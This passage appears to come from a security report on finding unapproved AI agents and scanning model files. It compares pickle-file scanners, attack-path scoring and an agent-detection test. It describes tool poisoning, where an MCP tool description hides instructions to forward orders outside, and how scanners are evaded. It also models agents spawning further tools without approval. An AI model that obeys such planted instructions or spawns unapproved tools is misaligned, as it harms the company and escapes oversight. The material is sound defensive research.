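| Method | Does it run the file? | Response to an unfamiliar function | Typical failure |
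|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanner with a denylist | No | Ignores it | Misses a dangerous function that nobody listed |
| Static scanner with an allowlist | No | Reports it | Reports many harmless models |
| Loader with an allowlist | Yes, but only permitted functions | Stops loading | Rejects harmless models, so people turn it off |
| Runtime scanner | Yes, in isolation | Records what it does | Misses code that stays inactive during the test |

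A static scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them. Qin and colleagues classify ModelScan as a denylist scanner, Fickling as an allowlist scanner, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, as a mixture. An attacker can evade a denylist by finding an unlisted function that does the same thing as a listed one. Qin and colleagues found that an attacker can also evade some scanners by referring to a function by number. Pickle looks up the number in a register that the file can alter, so the dangerous function's name need not appear where a scanner would expect it. Attackers can also pack a pickle file inside an archive that the machine-learning software opens but the scanner does not.

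Longer lists can't fully solve this, because the same function may be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Rebuilding some image-recognition models requires Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, but an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, is designed to tell the two cases apart by simulating the Pickle Machine step by step, without running the risky instructions, and then assessing each imported function by how the file uses it.

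Loaders with allowlists block code instead of reporting it. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has had one on by default since version 2.6. To estimate how often it would reject popular models, Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function outside the allowlist. Users want those models to work, so some libraries, such as the text-analysis library flair, turn the protection off. Kellas and colleagues' alternative, PickleBall, builds a separate allowlist from each library's source code, but it still rejected about a fifth of the harmless models in their test.

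A runtime scanner loads a model in isolation and monitors its behaviour. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents one called ModelShield. It identifies the file's format, generates a suitable input, such as a random image, and runs the model in a separate process with limits on memory and processor time. During the run, it records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of these calls, so ModelShield identifies which ones the model triggered and compares them with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour.

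This approach doesn't depend on function names, but ModelShield can report only what happens during the test. Code triggered only by a particular input may do nothing when the model receives a random image. Runtime scanning is also slower than reading a file. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and 90% of scans finished within 35.5 seconds, which is fast enough to check models as they arrive. Ali and Case recommend runtime scanning alongside static scanning, which can find code that never runs.

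### Agent tools and MCP servers

Each tool on an MCP server has a name, a description in ordinary language and a format for its inputs. The model reads the description to decide when to use the tool. In an attack called *tool poisoning*, an attacker hides instructions in the description, for example to send a copy of every order to an outside address. Fixed rules are poorly suited to detecting these instructions because they can be worded in so many ways. The server's code may also have ordinary flaws, such as passing untrusted text directly into a system command.

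AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to audit these servers. If the source code is available, the model first learns how the project is organised, then looks for flaws, and finally reviews its own list to remove false positives. It can open files, search the code and follow a suspicious value between files. If only a running server is available, the model calls the server's tools and tests how they behave. An attacker could plant instructions for the auditing model, so AI-Infra-Guard treats everything it reads as untrusted.

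A language model can find problems that no rule describes, but its results are less reproducible than those of rule-based checks. A finding may disappear on the second scan even though nobody fixed anything. Even a service with no findings is shadow AI if the company never approved it, as The Hacker News notes in its description of Bitdefender's tool.

### Ranking findings by attack path

Microsoft says that security teams face more issues each day than they have the resources to resolve, so they have to choose which to fix first. The danger a flaw poses depends on where it is as well as how severe it is, which the security industry rates on a standard scale called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Many tools therefore look for an *attack path*, a chain of weaknesses that leads from the internet to something valuable.

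Google Cloud publishes an outline of its method. The company first marks its high-value resources and gives each a priority of 10, 5 or 1. The software then simulates attackers who start on the public internet and try known techniques. In simplified form, the scores are:

$$\text{resource score} = \text{share of simulated attacks that succeed} \times \text{priority}$$

$$\text{finding score} = \text{resource score} \times \text{number of high-value resources the finding exposes}$$

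Suppose the retailer has three findings. The first, rated medium severity, is that the assistant's endpoint accepts requests from anyone on the internet. The second, also medium, is that the assistant's account can read the whole customer database. The third is a critical flaw in a library on a test server that has no route from the internet and holds no valuable data. The customer database has a priority of 10, and 60% of simulated attacks reach it through the endpoint and then the account.

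| Finding | Severity | Successful attacks through it | Priority | Resources exposed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint | Medium | 60% | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Excessive database access | Medium | 60% | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Flaw on the test server | Critical | 0% | None reached | 0 | 0 |

The test server ranks first by severity but last by attack path, because the two medium findings work together. An outsider needs the public endpoint to use the account, and needs the account's excessive access to reach the whole database. Fixing either finding blocks this path, and if no other path exists, both scores fall to zero at the next simulation.

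A finding that scores zero may still be dangerous, because Google Cloud's simulations leave out malicious or careless insiders, undiscovered flaws, and other companies' systems. If an employee can log in to the test server, for example, the critical flaw may still matter. The scores also depend on what the company has marked as valuable. If the retailer had given the customer database a priority of 1, the two medium findings would each have scored 0.6.

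Engelberg and colleagues use a different formula to keep a long list of minor problems from outranking a real path. They give each asset one score for its misconfigurations and another for its attack paths, and the larger of the two sets its base score:

$$B_{\text{mis}} = c\left(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - w_i)\right) \qquad B_{\text{vec}} = 1 - e^{-p/\tau}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of each misconfiguration, $c$ is a cap, $p$ is the number of attack paths that end at the asset, and $\tau$ controls how quickly extra paths stop adding to the score. Suppose the cap is 0.75 and $\tau$ is 1. Ten misconfigurations with a weight of 0.3 each give a score of 0.73, and a hundred more could not raise it above 0.75. Two attack paths give 0.86. The system then adjusts the base score for the asset's importance, such as whether it holds customer data.

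The researchers tested the system on a snapshot of 131,625 cloud resources and found that the scores responded as intended when they changed the settings or removed parts of the formula. This is evidence that the formula works as designed, but it does not show that attackers target the assets with the highest scores, which a security team would need to know.

### What "continuous" means

Vendors describe AI-SPM as continuous, which can mean any of three things. A *scheduled scan* records the system's state at fixed times. A *change-triggered scan* starts after an event such as a code update or a user login. *Constant telemetry* records events as they occur.

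Google Cloud runs its attack simulations on a schedule, about every six hours, or at least once a day in larger organisations. A change to a customer's systems doesn't start a new simulation, so if an engineer exposes a database just after one, the scores may not reflect it for six hours or more. Bitdefender's tool also looks for AI software during a scheduled risk scan. Canale and Soulis's Agent Detector scans two minutes after each login and then every hour.

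A schedule works well for things that stay in place. An hourly scan will find a public endpoint that has been open for a month, but it can easily miss a script that runs briefly and leaves nothing behind. If an agent runs once for $d$ minutes at a random time, and an instantaneous scan takes place every $T$ minutes, the chance that a scan falls within the run is

$$P(\text{caught}) = \frac{d}{T} \qquad \text{for } d \le T$$

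If an agent runs for five minutes, an hourly scan has a 5/60, or about 8%, chance of happening during the run. With a scan every six hours, the chance falls to 1.4%. The tool would have to scan every five minutes to be certain of scanning during the run, and it would still have to recognise the agent.

Repeated scans are more likely to catch an agent. If the same agent runs once a day at a random time, an hourly scan has about a 35% chance of catching it at least once in five days and a 93% chance in thirty. But many scripts run on fixed schedules, and a scan that runs on the hour will never catch a script that runs from 9:10 to 9:15 every morning. Canale and Soulis found in their own tests that the timing of the scans determined whether they caught an agent that worked in short bursts. When they scanned the same agent at random intervals instead, they detected it in 15 of 40 scans.

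Continuous logging would remove most of this gap. Sysmon, a Windows logging tool, can record each program that starts, each network connection, and each request to look up an internet address. A rule could report any program that looks up a model provider's address and starts a command shell, even if it runs for only five seconds. Canale and Soulis suggest such a rule but did not test it. The company would have to collect and store far more data, and the log would not show installed but unused software, so Canale and Soulis recommend combining logging with periodic scans.

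A company that scans each model file before loading it doesn't depend on how quickly the public site hosting the file finds a problem, though the company's own scanner still has to recognise the attack. Ali and Case found a model on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. It went undetected for three days after its upload, and people had downloaded it 108 times by the time ModelShield detected it.

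### How unapproved tools could multiply

Scan frequency would matter more if unapproved AI tools created other tools. Canale and Soulis argue that agents make this possible, because an agent can write scripts, schedule jobs and set up MCP servers without asking anyone. Some of what it creates may also be agents. They express this argument as a mathematical model.

They start with ordinary unapproved software, which employees adopt but which does not reproduce. Let $S_t$ be the number of unapproved tools in month $t$, and $A_t$ the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. These employees each acquire $\kappa$ tools a month, and a share $\delta$ of all unapproved tools disappears each month, either because the company retires them or because people stop using them:

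$$S_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)S_t + \kappa A_t$$

This total levels off. If all $N$ employees eventually become users, it settles at $\kappa N/\delta$. With agents, Canale and Soulis make two changes. Users create tools at a higher rate, $\rho$, and a fraction $\phi$ of the existing tools are agents that each create $\sigma$ new ones a month. If $X_t$ is the new total, then

$$X_{t+1} = (1 - \delta + \sigma\phi)X_t + \rho A_t$$

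If $\sigma\phi$, the rate at which tools create other tools, is smaller than $\delta$, the rate at which they disappear, the total still levels off, at $\rho N/(\delta - \sigma\phi)$. If $\sigma\phi$ is larger than $\delta$, the total grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents.

To illustrate this, Canale and Soulis assume that each user creates half a tool per month and that 5% of tools disappear each month. Their figures imply that existing tools create new ones at a rate of 10% a month, so the total eventually grows by 5% a month and doubles about every 14 months. If the company raises the disappearance rate to 15%, growth stops, but the total still settles at ten unapproved tools per employee, which is ten times the level without agents.

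Canale and Soulis state that the model includes no measurements. They know of no measurement of $\sigma$, the rate at which agents create further tools without a person's involvement, and they do not claim that any company is above the threshold. The model also assumes constant rates, so growth never stops once it begins. In a real company, computing budgets and the number of useful tools would limit growth. Some of the evidence that rapid growth is plausible comes from analysts' predictions and vendors' surveys.

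In the model, detection alone changes none of the rates. A company that finds every unapproved agent but removes none has the same $\delta$ as before. Detection matters only because a company can't deliberately retire a tool it doesn't know about.

### From a finding to a repair

AI-Infra-Guard's findings include the type of problem, its severity, the evidence and a suggested repair. To turn a finding into a ticket, the company must add an owner and a deadline. The inventory may list the owner, and company policy usually sets the deadline. The retailer might allow seven days to fix anything on a path to customer data and thirty days for the rest.

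Work can stall immediately if the inventory lists no owner for the asset. Even if it lists one, someone else may be responsible for the repair. The engineer who built the retailer's assistant can add a login to the endpoint, but the database team controls what the assistant's account can read. Google Cloud's *Toxic combinations and chokepoints overview* describes this problem in Google's own product. One deprecated service tier opens a ticket for each dangerous combination of weaknesses and separate tickets for related findings, which other people may be handling. Google advises customers to check on those tickets and, if necessary, ask their owners to prioritise them.

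The owner may first want to confirm that the problem is real, which can take much longer than the scan. Hugging Face's scanner flags one popular flair model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to review the model's operations by hand, then read the library's source code to check that the library needed those operations, to establish that the model was harmless. A team that receives many such warnings may stop investigating them carefully.

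A repair can also break something people use. If the database team restricts the assistant's account too tightly, the assistant may stop answering customers. The owner can ask for more time or have the company formally accept the risk. Google Cloud acknowledges that customers can't always fix a high-scoring finding and suggests studying the attack path for another way to reduce the danger. In the retailer's case, adding a login to the endpoint would block outsiders while the two teams worked out the right permissions.

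Many products also let staff "mute" a finding so that it stops appearing in their lists. In Google Cloud's product, the attack simulations leave out muted findings. If the retailer muted the finding about the public endpoint, the excessive database access might lose its high score, although an attacker could still use both.

Unapproved agents on laptops may need a different process, because the employee who installed the agent is the one who has to act. Agent Detector writes each finding to the computer's event log and, if the detection confidence is high enough, shows the user a notice with the company's AI policy. The user has to acknowledge the notice, which returns at every scan that still detects the agent. Canale and Soulis chose this design because they expect most such users to be acting in good faith. But the program never removes or blocks an agent, so one could keep running for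 months even if the user acknowledged every notice.

After a repair, the team can't rely on the result until the tool has checked the asset again. Microsoft says a resolved attack path can take up to 24 hours to disappear from the list in its product. If someone closes the ticket before then, the team knows that someone made a change, but not that the path is gone.

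## Controlled tests of tools that find AI agents

Canale and Soulis tested how often their own program, Agent Detector, finds the AI agents on a laptop, and compared it with three simpler methods. They know of no earlier academic study that compared such methods on a single set of programs. They started every test program themselves, so they knew which ones were agents and could count what each method missed. A company that runs a discovery tool on its own laptops can't count the missed agents, because it sees only what the tool reports.

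### The test programs

The researchers ran the test in November 2026 on one Windows 11 Home laptop. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, which are scripts that imitate an agent's activity without a model controlling them. Most contact a real model provider every five seconds with an invalid key, so the provider refuses the request and charges nothing. They also keep a command shell open and send it a harmless command each time. One variant uses an imitation model server on the laptop itself, another controls a web browser instead of a shell, and a third runs under the misleading name `updater.exe`.

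Three more programs were AI components but not agents, such as a script that calls a model but has no tools. The researchers scored these separately, because a tool that looks for agents doesn't have to report them.

Of the nine harmless programs, five were ordinary developer tasks, such as installing a package with npm, a tool that downloads JavaScript code. One script had inherited a setting for an AI service but never contacted one. The other three were *behavioural twins*, copies of the agent scripts changed to contact a service with no AI. For example, one agent calls Anthropic. Its twin is the same Python script, with the same shell, commands and timing, but it calls PyPI, a public index of Python packages, which makes it an ordinary automation script.

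Three harder cases tested known weak points:

- an agent that reaches its model through a relay, with the relay's unfamiliar address written into its code
- an agent that runs for five seconds and stops before the scan
- an agent inside Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL 2), which runs Linux programs in a virtual machine

### Four methods compared

The simplest method flags any program whose file name belongs to a known AI tool. The "interpreter rule" flags any program that runs scripts, such as Python, if it has an encrypted web connection and has started a command shell. The "any-program rule" applies the same test to every kind of program. Agent Detector also looks at connections and shells, but it first tries to establish that the program is using a model by checking the service the program contacts, its settings, or whether a model is running on the laptop.

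Each test program normally ran for about half a minute. The simpler methods checked the laptop about once a second during the last 24 seconds, while Agent Detector scanned three times. An AI coding agent ran the experiment, which caused a problem at first because Agent Detector correctly traced one of the test's MCP servers back to that agent. The researchers then changed how the test programs start, to separate them from the coding agent.

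They ran the test five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. The table shows the results for an ordinary user, where a program counts as flagged if a method flagged it in at least three of the five runs.

| Test programs | Product names | Interpreter rule | Any-program rule | Agent Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents with a constant connection and a shell | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
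| Similar agent under a misleading name | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent that uses a model on the laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent that controls a browser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent that connects intermittently | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detection rate, all 12 agents | 0% | 75% | 83% | 100% |
| 3 behavioural twins | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Package installation with npm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 other harmless programs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
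| False positive rate, all 9 harmless programs | 0% | 44% | 44% | 0% |
| 3 AI components | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hidden relay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five-second agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent inside WSL 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product-name method found none of the synthetic agents because none of them is a product. It did find the real AI tools running on the same laptop, so the result doesn't show that product lists work badly in general.

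The two behaviour rules found most of the agents but also flagged four of the nine harmless programs. That 44% depends heavily on how many twins the researchers included. Without the twins, each rule flagged one of the six remaining harmless programs (17%), the npm installation. This mistake would matter more in a workplace than in the test, because developers install packages all the time. The any-program rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and Windows Explorer, neither of which was built for the test.

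Neither rule uses the timing or size of encrypted traffic, though both contain useful clues. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents a method for identifying which agent produced a stream of traffic. Canale and Soulis cite an F1 score of 0.866 for this method, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested how well 13 methods could tell from an agent's traffic whether it was doing something malicious, with the internet addresses hidden. Of the 209 test cases, 189 were benign, so a method that never raised an alarm would have been 90% accurate. All 13 methods were at least 90% accurate, but seven caught fewer than half of the malicious cases. All of the traffic came from agents, so the results don't show whether any method could tell an agent from an npm installation.

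### Why Agent Detector's perfect score is too favourable

Agent Detector found two of the agents, one that calls OpenAI and another that connects intermittently, in three of five runs each. Counting every run separately, instead of scoring each agent by the majority of its runs, gives 56 detections out of 60, or 93%.

The sample is also small. With 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 74% to 100% for Agent Detector and 52% to 98% for the any-program rule, so the test can't show which detects a larger share of agents. Nine harmless programs are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless program in five would still have a 13% chance of flagging none of nine picked at random ($0.8^9 \approx 0.13$).

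The score also depends on what counts as finding an agent. For 10 of the 12 agents, Agent Detector reported that the program was using a model and had started a shell. For the intermittent agent and the one that controls a browser, it reported a connection to a model provider but no shell. It reports the same thing for a script that calls a model and has no tools, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that counting such a finding as a detected agent is generous. If a detection had to include a shell, Agent Detector would score 10 out of 12, the same as the any-program rule, but still with no false positives.

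A bigger problem is that the researchers changed the program after seeing its results. The first version flagged the harmless script that had inherited an AI setting, so they changed the rule that caused this. The next version missed all four agents whose providers use a content-delivery network, a set of servers that many unrelated sites share, so it found at most eight of the 12 agents (67%). It missed them because of an error in how it searched the DNS cache, the computer's temporary record of internet names it has looked up. The published scores are for a third version, which corrects the error.

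The researchers say the five programs that revealed these errors no longer show how well Agent Detector would perform on unfamiliar cases. The earlier 67% is probably a better estimate, although it comes from the same small set of agents.

The scans also ran seconds after each agent started, which made detection easier. Agent Detector can recognise a provider behind a shared network only if the provider's name is in the DNS cache. In three repetitions of a separate experiment, the researchers kept a connection open to each of four such providers for six minutes and scanned every 15 seconds. All the connections stayed open, but Agent Detector recognised none of them after 295 seconds. It recognised the OpenAI connection for 55 seconds in the first repetition, for ten seconds in the second and not at all in the third. If an agent opened a connection to one of these providers at 9:05 and kept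 it open, an hourly scan at 10:00 would probably not recognise it.

This problem doesn't affect agents that call Anthropic, because Anthropic publishes the range of addresses reserved for its service. Half of the 12 synthetic agents in the test used Anthropic, so agents would be harder to find at a company whose employees mostly use other providers.

Even when an agent uses Anthropic, Agent Detector can find it only while it is connected. The 15 detections in 40 random scans mentioned earlier were of the intermittent agent, which called Anthropic every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. The agent was connected during 18 of those scans, so Agent Detector caught it most of the time it was connected. Agent Detector found a connection and a shell together in only four scans. It would need to detect both if the provider were behind a shared network, so it would find the same agent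 in about one scan in ten.

The main score excludes the three harder cases, all of which Agent Detector missed. It didn't recognise the relay's address, the five-second agent had already stopped, and Windows doesn't list the programs and connections inside the Linux subsystem. Including these cases would lower its detection rate to 12 out of 15, or 80%. The behaviour rules flagged the agent with the hidden relay, so their scores would be 67% and 73% with all three cases included. Such misses can happen even when an employee isn't hiding anything. According to Canale and Soulis, many home-made scripts run for only a few seconds.

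### Ordinary and administrator rights

A company would normally run Agent Detector with system-level rights, which let it read Windows' record of past programs and inspect other users' programs. To approximate this, the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights. The three simpler methods scored the same as before. Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents, down from all 12 in the earlier test, and again had no false positives.

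The drop came from the timing of the scans, not the extra rights. Agent Detector found the OpenAI agent in all five administrator runs but missed the intermittent agent in all five. The scans and the intermittent agent's calls both followed a regular schedule, so the scans fell at nearly the same point in the agent's cycle in every run. The program detected this agent only if the third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start. Five runs on such a schedule provide much less evidence than five scans at random times.

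Administrator rights made more difference to the results for the real software on the laptop. With ordinary rights, Agent Detector's results matched a separate checklist of nine AI tools, of which five were installed, three had left only folders behind, and one was absent. The checklist draws on the same kinds of sources as Agent Detector, so both could miss the same tools. With administrator rights, the program also reported two background services as active, one from Claude Desktop and one from OpenAI's Codex. These services run whether or not anyone is using the applications, so a company that counted them as agents in use would overstate its shadow AI.

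### Coding agents that leave standard files

Agents are much easier to detect when they leave files with known names. *AgentTorrent* (2026) is a dataset of files from GitHub that developers use to configure coding agents. It checked its search method on 100 repositories where the method had already found something. Reviewers identified 386 configuration files or folders in them, and the method had found 383 (99%). In another 200 repositories where the method had found nothing, reviewers found one that it had missed.

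The reviewers were AI agents working from vendors' documentation, so they may have missed kinds of files that the documentation does not describe. The results support searching repositories for well-known coding agents, but they are little evidence that the same search would find the retailer's customer-service assistant, which may have no configuration file. A configuration file also shows only that somebody prepared a repository for an agent, not that the agent is running.

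### Tests of commercial products

As of early December 2026, no independent organisation appears to have published a measured comparison of commercial products that discover agents. Canale and Soulis compare the design of their program with that of Microsoft's tool, but they did not run Microsoft's tool on their test programs.

Some published comparisons sound like tests but are not. *Shadow AI Is Exploding*, from the one-person website SASECompare, is presented as a test of eight vendors of cloud-based network security and concludes that discovery is "largely solved". However, its methodology note says the ratings are based on capabilities described in official documentation and other public sources. A "yes" for discovery therefore means that the vendor documents the feature, but does not show how many agents the product would find.

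Established laboratories test related products. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-June 2026* (2026) compares how well 16 business security products protect computers against threats. NSS Labs has published a method for testing "AI protection systems", which monitor AI applications from outside and enforce rules on them. Its testers make hundreds of thousands of attempts to get past these products, for example by hiding instructions or misusing an agent's tools. Such a test can show how well a product guards the AI connected to it, but not whether it can find an agent that nobody has connected.

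*FP-Agent* (2026) compares a research method with Cloudflare's commercial bot detection. Both are meant to recognise AI agents that visit a website, which is a different problem from finding the agents on a company's own computers.

### From finding agents to preventing incidents

Tests like the one of Agent Detector measure whether a tool finds an AI agent, which is the first step toward preventing an incident. The synthetic agents in that test had no excessive permissions for a tool to detect, and no attacker tried to exploit them. The test also did not measure whether employees stop using an agent after they see Agent Detector's notice.

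The benefit of better discovery depends on the other four links. If each of those works 80% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, finding all 40 agents instead of 15 would raise the share of attacks prevented from about 15% to 41%.

Canale and Soulis propose running Agent Detector silently on a group of employees' laptops for a few weeks. This would measure false positives during real work and show how common home-made agents are, but not whether the tool affects incidents. To test that, a company could turn on a discovery tool and its usual repair process on a randomly chosen half of its laptops, then compare incidents between the two halves a year later.

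A controlled test of a tool that finds AI agents would have to be large, because incidents are rare. If 1% of laptops had an agent-related incident each year and the tool halved that rate, a company would need about 4,700 laptops in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It would also need to look for incidents in the same way in both groups. Otherwise, the tool might reveal incidents that would have gone unnoticed, and the group that had it could look less safe.

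## Controlled tests of scanners for malicious model files

Researchers share a labelled collection of harmless and malicious model files, so they can compare scanners for these files more directly than they can compare tools that find agents. Kellas and colleagues assembled the collection to test their loader, PickleBall, and three other research groups have since reused it. Ali and Case used it to compare their runtime scanner, ModelShield, with six other tools.

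### The PickleBall test set

The set contains 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, all based on pickle. To choose the harmless ones, Kellas and colleagues identified 16 libraries that load popular models on Hugging Face, then collected models for those libraries with at least 100 downloads a month. Two earlier scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two malicious models themselves.

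This choice probably makes scanners look better than they are. Apart from the two home-made files, the set contains only attacks that some scanner had already caught. The files were also public, so designers of later tools could study them first.

At least one of the 84 files labelled malicious is mislabelled. Three groups examined that file, a language model, and concluded that it contains no attack. PickleBall blocked all 84 files, so its perfect score includes a false alarm.

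### How ModelShield links behaviour to the model

ModelShield's main difficulty is identifying which recorded system calls the model caused, because many come from the machine-learning library or other software on the machine.

ModelShield wraps the library's functions for loading and running models. When a program calls one of these functions, the wrapper attaches an identifier to the thread (the strand of the program doing the work) and records whether the model is loading or running. A probe inside Linux copies this information onto every system call from that thread. Any new threads or programs that the thread starts inherit the link to the model.

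ModelShield then compares the labelled calls with its 195 patterns, most of which are series of steps. One pattern for stolen credentials matches when a model opens a file of login details, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends roughly as much data there as it read. Without the condition on the amount of data, a model that read an ordinary network settings file and separately downloaded its weights could falsely match a theft pattern.

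Reading a sensitive file generally doesn't trigger an alert unless something harmful follows. This rule reduces false positives, but ModelShield can miss code that runs without doing anything it recognises as harmful. Its list of patterns can also have gaps. Ali and Case had a language model, GPT-5.5, review the recorded calls of 10,000 models that ModelShield had cleared. GPT-5.5 found one model that ran an unexpected command, and Ali and Case added a pattern for it.

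ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds to scan a model, compared with 2.3 seconds for ModelScan and 0.07 seconds for PickleScan. Its mean is 17.8 seconds, so a company could scan 300 models on one machine in about an hour and a half. These times exclude downloads. ModelShield doesn't accept files larger than 5 gigabytes.

### Results for seven tools

Ali and Case report these errors on the PickleBall set:

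| Tool | Method | False positives (of 252) | Misses (of 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | Runs the model, looks for malicious patterns | 0 | 37 |
| ModelScan | Reads the file, uses a denylist | 16 | 9 |
| PickleScan | Reads the file, uses a denylist and an allowlist | 16 | 5 |
| PickleBall | Loads the file, permits only listed functions | 51 | 0 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file, looks for dangerous functions and known flaws | 91 | 2 |
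| Fickling | Reads the file, uses an allowlist | 252 | 82 |
| DynaHug | Loads the file, looks for unusual system calls | 252 | 0 |

Every tool missed malicious files, flagged harmless ones, or did both. ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 44% of the malicious files, while PickleBall stopped all the malicious files but rejected 20% of the harmless ones. ModelScan and PickleScan flagged the same 16 harmless models, and their results fell between those of ModelShield and PickleBall.

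DynaHug's result is weak evidence of how well it would work in its intended use. The tested version based its definition of normal on text-generation models, and it classified everything in the test as abnormal, including the image and audio models.

ModelShield caught all 29 disguised samples that Ali and Case took from earlier publications, while no existing scanner caught them all. Ali and Case gave most of these samples a payload (the attacker's code) that produces visible activity when it runs, which makes them easier for a runtime scanner to detect.

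### Malicious files that do no harm

ModelShield's 37 misses have several causes, and many involve files that did nothing harmful during the test.

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The code only prints a message | 16 |
| The code runs but does nothing else that ModelShield treats as harmful | 7 |
| The code needs a software package that was not installed | 5 |
| The code works only on Windows | 4 |
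| The code fails because of an error or a missing file | 4 |
| The label is wrong | 1 |

Ali and Case point out that none of these files was missed because ModelShield recorded a malicious sequence but failed to recognise it. The miss rate depends on which files are counted. If we exclude the mislabelled file, the four that fail and the 23 that run harmlessly, ModelShield missed nine of the remaining 56, or 16%. It caught five of those nine when the researchers installed the missing packages, which would lower the rate to 7%.

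For a company, the lower figures are probably too generous. A security team would probably want to know about a file that prints "hacked". It does no damage, but it shows that the publisher put unexpected code in a model, and the next version could do something worse. The nine files that needed a different environment matter more, because their code could run on another computer. For example, a scanner that runs on Linux could clear a file that later attacks a data scientist's Windows laptop.

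Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, had to make the same decision about harmless payloads. Their runtime scanner, RE-MOAT, reverses ModelShield's approach by listing the actions that each machine-learning library normally takes while loading or running a model and flagging anything else. The list has only 27 distinct entries because models that use the same library behave much alike.

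The researchers tested RE-MOAT on 334 files from the PickleBall set, and it raised no false alarms. Under the original labels, with one correction, it missed 21 of 80 malicious files (26%). The researchers argue that these 21 files aren't malicious, since nearly all of them only print a message or fail to run. They therefore also report a miss rate of zero, which is correct only if they are right about those files.

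The tests were not equally hard, so RE-MOAT's better result (26%, against 44% for ModelShield) may not mean it works better. Digregorio and colleagues installed every package the files needed and removed three Windows-only files before testing. Ali and Case did not include RE-MOAT in their comparison.

### Which harmless models a strict loader rejects

PickleBall adds a median of only 0.42 milliseconds to a model's loading time. Its main drawback is that it rejected 51 harmless models.

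Those failures were concentrated in a few libraries. Two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, accounted for 44 of the 51. PickleBall loaded 96% of the other harmless models. For comparison, Kellas and colleagues also tested the allowlist loader built into PyTorch, which loaded every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four.

A company's failure rate therefore depends on which libraries it uses. Both loaders accepted all 76 models from a popular library for comparing texts, so a retailer that used only that library might never notice the protection. A warehouse team that counts boxes with YOLO would constantly see models fail to load and might turn the protection off.

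PickleBall also takes some work to set up. The researchers had to edit the code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could build allowlists from it.

### Why most alerts can be false

A scanner with a low false positive rate may still produce mostly false alerts. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) recorded system calls while loading models from Hugging Face and flagged models that made certain calls, such as opening a network connection. It flagged 86 of 12,973 models, but 72 of those alerts (84%) were false. The 72 harmless models had briefly opened and closed a connection point on the same computer. ModelShield links calls together and looks for multi-step patterns, which is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

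The 84% is the share of the older program's alerts that were false, while PickleBall's 20% is the share of harmless models it rejected, so the two are not comparable. By PickleBall's measure, the older program's false positive rate was only 0.6%. Most of its alerts were still false because it flagged only 14 malicious models.

If a fraction $\pi$ of models is malicious, a scanner detects a fraction $d$ of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones, then

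$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

In the PickleBall test, 83% of PickleScan's alerts were real, a share that was so high partly because a quarter of the models were malicious. If one model in 1,000 were malicious, close to the rate that Casey and colleagues found, only about one in 70 alerts would be real, assuming the same error rates. A company that downloads models only from well-known publishers might see even fewer attacks, and therefore a larger share of false alerts.

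ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless models, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to pin down its false positive rate. The 95% confidence interval runs up to about 1.5%. If the true rate were that high and one model in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than one alert in 25 would be real. Narrowing that range would require tests on many thousands of ordinary models.

A scanner can raise few false alarms on a test set and still miss many of the malicious models in it. Kellas and colleagues found that the older program flagged no harmless models in the PickleBall set but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones.

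### The same scanner with different results

Qin and colleagues built a larger test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. All but nine of the malicious models come from the PickleBall set, but some scanners still performed very differently from one test to another. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the miss rate.

| Scanner | Ali and Case | Digregorio and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
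|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 6%, 11% | 6%, 9% | 5%, 8% |
| PickleScan | 6%, 6% | Not tested | 29%, 0% |
| Fickling | 100%, 98% | 38%, 0% | 99.5%, 1% |

PickleScan's false positive rate rose from 6% to 29% on the new harmless models. The researchers included 21 models that they judged harmless but Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, so these models were almost certain to add false positives, but they explain less than two percentage points of the increase. The rest presumably comes from newer models that use functions PickleScan doesn't recognise as safe.

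PickleScan's miss rate of 0% is too low, because Qin and colleagues left out files that a scanner couldn't read. PickleScan failed to read 18 files, seven of them malicious. If a company treated unreadable files as safe, the miss rate would be 8%. If it blocked them, it would stop all seven malicious files but also reject 11 harmless ones.

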